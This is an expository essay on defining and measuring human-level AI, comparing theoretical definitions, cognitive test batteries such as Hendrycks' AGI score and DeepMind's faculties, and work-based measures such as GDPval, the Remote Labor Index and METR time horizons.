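Some critics think the whole project is impossible because of a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search. There is a finite set X of options and a finite set Y of possible scores, and a function f gives each option its score. An algorithm tries options one at a time, never repeats one, and may use the scores so far to choose the next. For any two such algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of trials m, and any sequence of scores d,

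Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all functions f from X to Y

If every possible function counts equally, every search algorithm has the same chance of getting any given sequence of scores, so on average none does better than random search.

For example, if each of three boxes may or may not hold a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. Ann opens box 1 and then box 2. Bob opens box 3, then opens box 1 if he found a prize or box 2 if he did not. Each finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, and no other strategy for opening two boxes does better.

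Now suppose that prizes always come in neighbouring pairs, so they are either in boxes 1 and 2 or in boxes 2 and 3. Someone who knows this opens box 2 first and always finds a prize there. If the two arrangements are equally likely, Ann and Bob each find a prize in their first box only half the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because six of the eight arrangements never happen.

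Legg and Hutter replied to their critics that the No Free Lunch theorem and its standard variants do not apply to universal intelligence, because they do not weight environments equally. The real world isn't an equal mixture of all possible functions either, most of which are patternless noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. The theorem does show that a learner can't do better than chance without assuming something about the world. General intelligence in a structured world needs assumptions that fit that structure, but they don't have to be different for every task.

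### Skill relative to prior knowledge and practice

Universal intelligence does not depend on how an agent acquired its abilities. Legg and Hutter accepted that a huge table of ready-made answers would score highly if it worked across enough environments. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, took the opposite view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a system skill at any known task by programming in the knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Skill at chess, which nobody is born with, is therefore better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine.

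Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For one task and one course of training, a system's score is

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He then averages over the possible courses of training, weighted by their probabilities, and over a chosen range of tasks. The last three terms are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that can do the task. Priors are the share of that program already present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, added up step by step. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that shortest program that would still be missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

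Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a task, with value × skill equal to 1:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner, which needs every lesson four times | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary skill test would give all three the same mark, but Chollet's formula gives the third a zero because the task doesn't require it to adapt.

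Because the formula relies on shortest programs, nobody can calculate it for a real system either. Chollet offered the ARC-AGI puzzles as a practical substitute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the examinee must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different rule.

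A fair comparison of efficiency requires similar starting knowledge, so Chollet's puzzles require only the knowledge that psychologists think humans are born with. This "core knowledge" covers objects that persist and move as wholes, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He excludes language and other acquired knowledge. Any measure of efficiency also needs a range of tasks, and he restricts his to tasks that matter to people because he thinks this is the only range we can meaningfully assess at present.

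François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" compares intelligence to physical fitness. Athletes who do well in one sport tend to do well in others, so testing people on many sports would produce a general factor much like g, yet the fittest person alive could not survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms.

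Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our intuitive idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. For a forecaster, the more serious problem may be that a system can be useful without learning efficiently. A system that needed a million times more practice than a person, but could then do every job, would score very poorly on Chollet's measure and still transform the economy.

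### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

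Hassabis said that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed to chess and modern science, which people invented with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering. According to the investment site Webull, LeCun replied that they largely disagreed about words. He accepted that the brain is Turing complete in theory (able to carry out any computation, given unlimited resources) but said that in practice it is very inefficient at most problems and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

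Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is poor at chess by the standard of ordinary computers. They say we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They add that spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each.

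Both sides rely on standards that don't separate people from machines very well. In LeCun's count of functions, a yes-or-no rule for 50-bit strings has about 10^15 entries, and most such rules have no description much shorter than the full list, which takes about 140 terabytes. No brain or computer with less storage could hold a typical one, so nothing is general by this standard. The argument about finite energy is also weaker if tasks share structure, since practice at one then helps with others. On the other side, a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory is also Turing complete, but nobody considers it intelligent for that reason. Running a program is much easier than discovering it, so Hassabis's claim that brains could learn anything computable needs more support than Turing completeness provides.

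LeCun seems right that much of this disagreement is about words. Both men could accept that people have a wide but limited range of abilities, and a forecast of when machines will match that range does not depend on whether we call it general.

### What a forecaster can use

Neither formula defines a human level of intelligence. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score on theirs, but suspected that they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Chollet's formula includes a threshold of sufficient skill for each task, but he describes the threshold as subjective and leaves the value of each task to the person doing the measuring. Goldfeder and colleagues require better-than-human performance on everything "important", but give no rule for deciding which tasks are important.

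The theories are more useful for finding gaps in a proposed definition. If someone predicts that AI will match people at "most tasks", Legg and Hutter's work suggests asking which tasks count and how much weight each gets. Chollet's suggests asking whether the machine may practise beforehand, and for how long. A forecaster who wants to measure learning could, for instance, commission a new card game and ask whether, by 2030, an AI system that has never seen it can play for ten hours and then equal the median score of a group of adults tested after the same amount of play.

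## Building a battery of cognitive tests

Legg and Hutter, like Chollet, started from tasks in general, so their formulas don't specify a human level. The designer of a cognitive battery instead starts with the abilities that adults have, picks tasks for each one, and counts a machine as human-level if it does as well on those tasks as a stated group of people. Each of these steps involves choices that can change the result by many points.

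*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes an unusually detailed battery. The paper's 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped write the Woodcock-Johnson tests. The paper defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, where versatility means breadth of skill and proficiency means depth. The battery measures this with a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and a system that reaches 100 is an AGI.

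### Ten abilities at ten points each

The battery covers ten broad abilities from CHC theory, the layered model of human ability, and gives each 10 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they doubt that reasoning about unfamiliar problems necessarily predicts performance on many other tests in AI systems, as it does in people. If it did, it might deserve more weight. They accept that other weights could be reasonable too.

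Each ability then splits into narrower skills. The table lists these skills and the points assigned to each, along with the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Narrower skills and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
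| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, stories and events 3, exact wording or design 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding made-up answers 4 | 4 | 4 |
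| Visual processing | Perception 4, making images and videos 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple skills at 1 each, such as reading and reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

Many of the items are easy for people, such as how many times the letter t occurs in "tennessee", or whether making a sandwich usually takes longer than baking a loaf of bread. A theory of mind question describes a shopper who picks up a can of crisps with mould inside, and asks whether she is likely to know about the mould. A question about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, asks for Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought one.

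A system earns the single point for adaptation by making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The examinee sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as matching colours, and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning. For long videos, the examiner shows a film of up to three hours and asks about the plot, sometimes including a question whose answer isn't in the film.

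### How a grader awards the points

An ordinary AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions. This makes scoring easy, but developers can train on the questions or very similar ones, and a fixed set rarely covers the whole skill it is meant to test. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore specify tasks instead of a dataset. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. To catch memorisation, the grader should rephrase questions or try similar ones.

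The battery still relies heavily on named benchmarks. The authors say they usually treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient. In the detailed instructions, though, meeting many of the thresholds is sufficient, provided the system also passes checks for memorisation and robustness. A score above 95 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, earns both points for arithmetic. An error rate below the human rate of 5.83 per cent on a standard set of clear recordings earns two of the four points for speech recognition.

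The rules for partial credit vary widely. In science, a system that is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology gets the full two points, because the battery tests for a decent knowledge of science, not for knowledge of every subject. The rule for visual reasoning is much stricter. A system needs more than 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests whether it can read the hands of a clock. A system that scored 95 per cent on the other four and 78 per cent on the clocks would get no points for visual reasoning.

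Perception has an odd rule in between, which gives two points for proficiency at one of five tasks and four points for proficiency at all five. A system could go from one task to four without its score changing. Progress will therefore tend to show up in jumps, and a two-point rise may reflect only a small improvement that crossed a threshold.

Some items have no numerical threshold, so the grader has to decide whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, or whether a system is good enough at drawing complicated pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to produce their own estimates, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. This is sensible for researchers, who can replace a test once it stops being informative, but it is less suitable for settling a bet. Two honest graders could disagree by several points, and a single point can decide whether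 a system has reached 100.

### What "well-educated adult" means in the tests

The thresholds correspond to several kinds of person, although the definition suggests only one. The tests of speed and fluency compare the system with an average or typical well-educated adult. In most school subjects, the system needs a 5, the top mark, in an Advanced Placement exam, which American pupils take for university credit. A 5 often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or better among test-takers. The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the examinee works out the missing piece of a visual pattern, and full marks require the 90th percentile of a human population.

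That last rule alone means only about one person in ten could score 100. The same person would also need to solve competition geometry problems, do multivariable calculus, and track a stream of pictures and a stream of sounds at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered the whole battery, and that a college degree isn't enough. So a forecast that AI will reach 100 on this scale is a forecast that it will match a rare all-rounder. Many graduates would presumably fall short, though nobody doubts that they have human-level intelligence.

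### From 27 per cent to 57

The first version of *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of 58 per cent, the figure quoted in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). The current version gives 57 per cent. In August 2026, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues' web page for the paper still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 per cent score is for a system from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

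The subscores give several reasons not to extrapolate the total score in a straight line. The total rose by about 12 points a year between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. But 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from visual processing, auditory processing, and working memory for images and mixed media, where GPT-4 had scored zero. The graded version of GPT-4 could not handle images or sound at all, and a developer can add those missing abilities only once.

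The remaining 43 points are also unevenly spread. Ten are in long-term memory storage, seven in speed and six in retrieval, and none of these three scores changed between the two models. More than half of the points left in 2025 were therefore in areas with no measured progress, which could make the line too optimistic. It could also be too pessimistic if a single advance, such as a good method of continual learning, added all ten storage points at once. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought 100 per cent was unlikely within a year.

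The speed scores show how much the result depends on the conditions of the test. GPT-5 can read, write and calculate quickly, but it is slow with images and sound, and it often takes a long time when it reasons before answering, which lowers its score. A developer could perhaps raise this score somewhat with faster chips, without making the model any better at solving problems.

### The zero for memory

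Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Most of a language model's extensive knowledge comes from training, after which its parameters normally stay fixed. It can then use new information only while the text is in its context window, the material it can process at one time. Demis Hassabis described the same limitation in February 2026, saying that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

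The battery's tests of storage require a new session, so that the system can't rely on its context window. In one, the system reads a new 3,000-word story, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then has to explain the plot and the characters' motives. In another, a user asks it to sign formal emails one way and emails to a partner another way. After a week's worth of experience, the grader checks whether it still does so without a reminder. In other tests, the system has to recall a phone number, a limerick or the face that went with a name. The grader has to switch off external tools such as internet search.

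People who use AI systems get around the problem with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a programmer who wants help with a large project can put all its code in the context window at the start of each session. The model then seems to remember the project, but it is reading the code again every time. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it learns.

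Their other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. This reduces hallucinations, but they argue it hides two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting, updatable memory of its own experience. They warn that mistaking contortions for real breadth can lead to wrong estimates of when AGI will arrive.

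Whether that warning is right depends on what the forecast is about. Switching off the aids makes sense if the question is whether AI has the same component abilities as a person, but if the question is what AI can accomplish, the aids matter only when they fail. People also use contortions, such as keeping a diary to make up for a poor memory. The battery isn't completely consistent about excluding aids, because it allows internet search for questions about current affairs.

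A chatbot's score can depend on what the grader counts as part of the system. Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. Such a chatbot might earn the point for remembering preferences if the grader counts these notes as part of the system, but not if the grader counts them as an external tool.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues take the opposite view in their March 2026 framework. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside, and because results from the bare model are a poor guide to how the product will perform. They describe memory by how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately, whatever the mechanism. They admit that this has awkward results. A model's intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around it, as if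 a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And if a system searches the internet for a historical date, the test doesn't measure its memory for history. They would settle such problems test by test, but insist that the people in the comparison should have the same tools as the AI.

Their taxonomy also has ten parts, although it divides the mind differently. Eight are basic faculties:

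- Perception is taking in and processing information from the senses, or from text.
- Generation is producing speech, text or actions.
- Attention is focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- Learning is acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory is keeping and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition is knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it.
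- Executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits, keep behaviour directed at a goal.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the basic faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues include them because a system might have every basic faculty and still be bad at using them together.

Much of the detail concerns abilities that AI benchmarks rarely test. Metacognition includes confidence calibration. If a well-calibrated system gives 80 per cent confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. Prospective memory means remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. Forgetting is also on the list, because a memory full of outdated information is harder to use.

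The two lists divide abilities differently, although each has ten entries. Mathematics is a tenth of the score in the Hendrycks battery, and GPT-5 got full marks for it. In DeepMind's taxonomy, mathematics is just part of reasoning and of problem solving. Social ability is a full faculty in that taxonomy, while Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind two points and spread the rest of social skill over other items, such as recognising emotions in faces. A brilliant mathematician with no understanding of people would therefore do better on the Hendrycks list than on DeepMind's. Equal weights can't be neutral, because someone first has to decide what counts as one ability.

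Burnell and colleagues think that earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks battery, don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The second criticism seems justified because, although some of the Hendrycks thresholds come from human results, nobody gave the whole battery to a sample of adults. DeepMind's profiles would show the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each faculty.

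The DeepMind proposal also sets stricter rules for the tests. The tasks should be held out, or kept private so that no system can train on them, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Each task should target a particular ability. The tasks for each faculty should vary in format, because format alone can raise or lower the scores of both people and machines. The results should include a measure of uncertainty, which can come from poor tasks, tests that don't isolate the intended faculty, and randomness in the systems.

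These are good rules, but so far they are only a plan. The paper's three cognitive profiles describe hypothetical systems, so there is no figure to compare with the 57 per cent for GPT-5. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are not good enough to fill in a profile reliably. They found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public. They acknowledge that researchers still need to show how weakness in each faculty affects real-world performance.

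### What the Kaggle contest produced

To help fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries on each faculty and $25,000 for each of four overall winners.

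*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), a contest entrant's account, describes a benchmark for executive functions. According to the account, the contest's premise was that general benchmarks don't separate recall from reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to something in its training data.

Members of the Kaggle community called one of the $25,000 prizewinners "blatant AI slop", according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. This is a hostile report from a website about building software without writing code, and a test that an AI helped to write could still be good. Researchers would have to check whether the winning tests measure the faculties they are named after, which a month-long contest can't establish. A public contest is also poorly suited to supplying held-out tasks, unless the entrants keep their questions private.

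In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a separate benchmark of 544 prompts that test reliability (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). Kelly is also a co-author of the framework. The benchmark is meant to show whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

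If a model has a 95 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 60 per cent chance of getting it right ten times in a row. On questions like this, it would score 95 per cent on an ordinary benchmark and 60 per cent on a consistency test that requires ten correct answers to each. Whoever designs a battery has to state which of the two counts as being able to do a task.

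### Rating the tasks instead of adapting human tests

Both of these frameworks begin with a list of human abilities and look for tests of each. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the work behind the ADELE blog, Lexin Zhou and colleagues instead started with the questions and rated how much of each ability they demand. They wrote 18 rubrics, covering abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and social understanding, along with several fields of knowledge. Each rubric describes questions at each level, from 0, where the ability isn't needed, to 5 and above. A language model applied the rubrics to thousands of questions from existing benchmarks.

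Suppose a question asks for a child's dose of a medicine, given the child's weight and the strength of the tablets. It might be rated 3 for the medical knowledge it requires, 2 for arithmetic and 0 for social understanding. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 for medical knowledge but only 1 for arithmetic will probably get the dose wrong, and the ratings suggest that its weak arithmetic would be the cause.

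This makes it easier to apply the results to new tasks. An average score of 70 per cent on a benchmark is little help in predicting how a system will do on a question from elsewhere, whereas a set of ability levels gives a prediction for any question that someone has rated. The ratings can also be used to spot a badly named benchmark, such as a test of logical reasoning that requires a lot of specialist knowledge. The main weakness is that the levels depend on the wording of the rubrics and on the language model that applies them.

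The scales are well suited to predicting whether a system will succeed at a task, but they don't define a human level. A 4 for medical knowledge describes how demanding a question is. A forecast of human-level AI would also require measuring what level a typical adult or a typical doctor reaches on the same scales.

The AI Capability Indicators, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2025, have nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth roughly represents full human ability. Experts describe what systems at each level can do and then judge where current AI belongs. In the first edition, which reflected AI in late 2024, they put it at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

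This format suits ministers and school authorities better than a table of benchmark scores, because a description of what machines can do is easier to connect with jobs and lessons. The levels are also coarse, so a system might improve a great deal within level 3 without reaching level 4, and the steps between levels needn't be equal. For a forecaster, "level 5 on all nine scales" is a clear enough target, as long as the OECD keeps updating its ratings and doesn't rewrite the levels.

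### What the batteries leave out

Two of the nine OECD scales cover a robot's ability to move, but the Hendrycks battery barely tests it. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The closest their battery comes to testing movement is controlling a mouse pointer, which may be virtual. A system with a perfect score might therefore be unable to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation. For now, they leave out the details of touch, smell and temperature sense because it's unclear how much these matter for intelligent behaviour.

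Creativity is one of the OECD's nine scales, but neither of the other two human-based lists gives it a separate place. Burnell and colleagues explain that creativity is hard to test because a creative product should be both new and good, and people disagree about what is good, especially when something is entirely new. They would instead test some of its ingredients, such as the ability to come up with many different ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues include tests of this kind under fluency, including one in which the test-taker lists as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute. Such tests are easy to mark, but listing uses for a pencil is very different from writing a good novel or developing a new scientific theory.

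Speed makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score but isn't one of DeepMind's faculties. Burnell and colleagues accept that it matters, since a self-driving car that identifies a hazard too late is no use. But speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, so they would measure it separately for every faculty. Separate measurement seems better for a definition of intelligence, because a faster data centre would not change a system's other scores. The choice makes little difference to GPT-5's result, which is 54 out of 90, or 60 per cent, if we drop speed from the Hendrycks battery and rescale the rest.

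DeepMind's framework also leaves out a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, such as its willingness to take risks and how well it is aligned with human values. Burnell and colleagues consider propensities critical for deciding whether to deploy a system. Two systems with identical cognitive profiles could differ greatly in how safe they are, so a forecast of human-level ability does not predict how safe the system will be.

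The last major omission is economic know-how. DeepMind's taxonomy includes legal, financial and medical knowledge as parts of memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised, economically valuable skills. In response to reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, they note that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent. They use the name "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they don't claim that their score predicts when it will come. Some dangerous systems could also arrive before AGI, since an AI that can design a pandemic virus or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on a power grid might still have no long-term memory or sense of rhythm.

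## Using paid work and task length as the measure

Someone who wants to know how AI will affect employment can look at the work itself instead of a list of mental abilities. Nilsson's employment test used whole jobs, which are hard to turn into an exam. Researchers now use smaller tasks that they can give to both people and machines, such as an office assignment, a freelance project, or a programming task they have timed people doing.

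### GDPval and the meaning of parity

OpenAI built its test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from economic statistics. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if a language model classed at least 60 per cent of its tasks as digital, weighted by importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year.

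Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the product the professional delivered. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For the published scores, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled products for 220 of the tasks, spending over an hour on each comparison.

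Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best system in 2025, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as approaching parity with experts. The score counts ties in the machine's favour, so a machine that won as often as it lost would score above 50 per cent. If 10 per cent of comparisons were ties, for example, the machine and the expert would each win 45 per cent, and the machine would score 55 per cent.

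The score also doesn't record how badly the machine loses. A system whose reports are a little better than the expert's half the time and dangerously wrong the other half would get the same score as one whose reports are always about as good as the expert's. The grading is fairly noisy too, since two experts agreed on only 71 per cent of comparisons. Some experts could probably tell which product came from a machine, because Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

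GDPval's biggest limitation is that each request contains everything the worker needs to know. In a real job, finding out what the client wants is often much of the work. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. The test also leaves out physical work, tasks that require talking to other people, and tasks that rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

OpenAI still uses the test. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the charts for its GPT-6.2 models include an internal "v2" of it. Newer models have very likely passed 47.6 per cent on the original tasks, but v2 scores can't simply be added to the same trend line.

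### The Remote Labor Index and its very different score

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), another work measure from the same month, gave a far lower figure. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours, but some took over 100, which raised the mean to 28.9 hours.

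An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Trained evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes but found that a design could satisfy every item and still be unprofessional. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass, and the best agent of October 2025 had a rate of 2.5 per cent.

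The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for GDPval. High agreement is expected when nearly every project fails, because even two evaluators who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. The agreement figure will be more informative once agents pass a larger share of projects.

The index also measures dollars earned, which is the total price of the projects an agent completes. This can differ widely from the automation rate. Half the projects cost $200 or less, while all of them together cost about $144,000. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50 per cent but earn no more than $24,000, or 17 per cent of the total.

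### Why two measures of work disagree

The length of the projects explains part of the gap between 47.6 and 2.5 per cent, but not all of it. Suppose a freelance project is a chain of seven-hour pieces, and a model has an independent 47.6 per cent chance of doing each one acceptably. It would complete a 28.9-hour project about 5 per cent of the time, which is close to the real result. But half the projects take 11.5 hours or less, and the model should complete roughly 30 per cent or more of those. These shorter projects alone would give an automation rate of about 15 per cent, well above the actual 2.5 per cent.

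The kind of work also seems to matter. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Their own test includes many other kinds of work, because software, research and writing are a small part of the freelance market and models are already relatively good at them. The standard for judging the work also differs. A grader ranking two floor plans may prefer the more attractive one, whereas a client will reject a plan that leaves out the stairs.

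Both results can be right because models in 2025 could do many well-described office assignments about as well as an expert, but could hardly ever complete a freelance project from start to finish. The GDPval result is more useful for predicting how much time AI could save a worker who checks its output, and the Remote Labor Index is more useful for predicting when a client could do without the worker. Neither 2025 score is a good guide to models released a year later.

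### How METR calculates a time horizon

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index report a percentage, which depends heavily on how hard the chosen tasks are. METR instead reports a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, one of the longest tasks, takes eight hours.

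METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 40 minutes and another takes 90, the length is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes. An AI agent then tries each task about eight times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

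Here t is the length of the task, σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for its index, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the function gives 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 4, which is a factor of 16. Getting from 15 minutes to four hours takes four doublings, so each doubling halves the odds. (In the formula, β is then the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.)

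| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The agent's 50 per cent horizon is one hour, and its 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. They estimated that the 50 per cent horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months on average.

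A one-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

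### What an hour of human work means

METR timed experts who were new to the particular project. In a METR test on a small set of problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A horizon of eight hours is therefore closer to a day's work for a newcomer than for an experienced employee, who might do the same task in an hour.

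METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation. On the two groups of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR might therefore list a task as taking four hours even though half the people who tried it never finished.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that experts set the lengths of 29 per cent of the tasks in METR's later suite, because METR had too few valid human times. It also finds that, for AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but its findings mean that equal multiples are not always equal amounts of progress.

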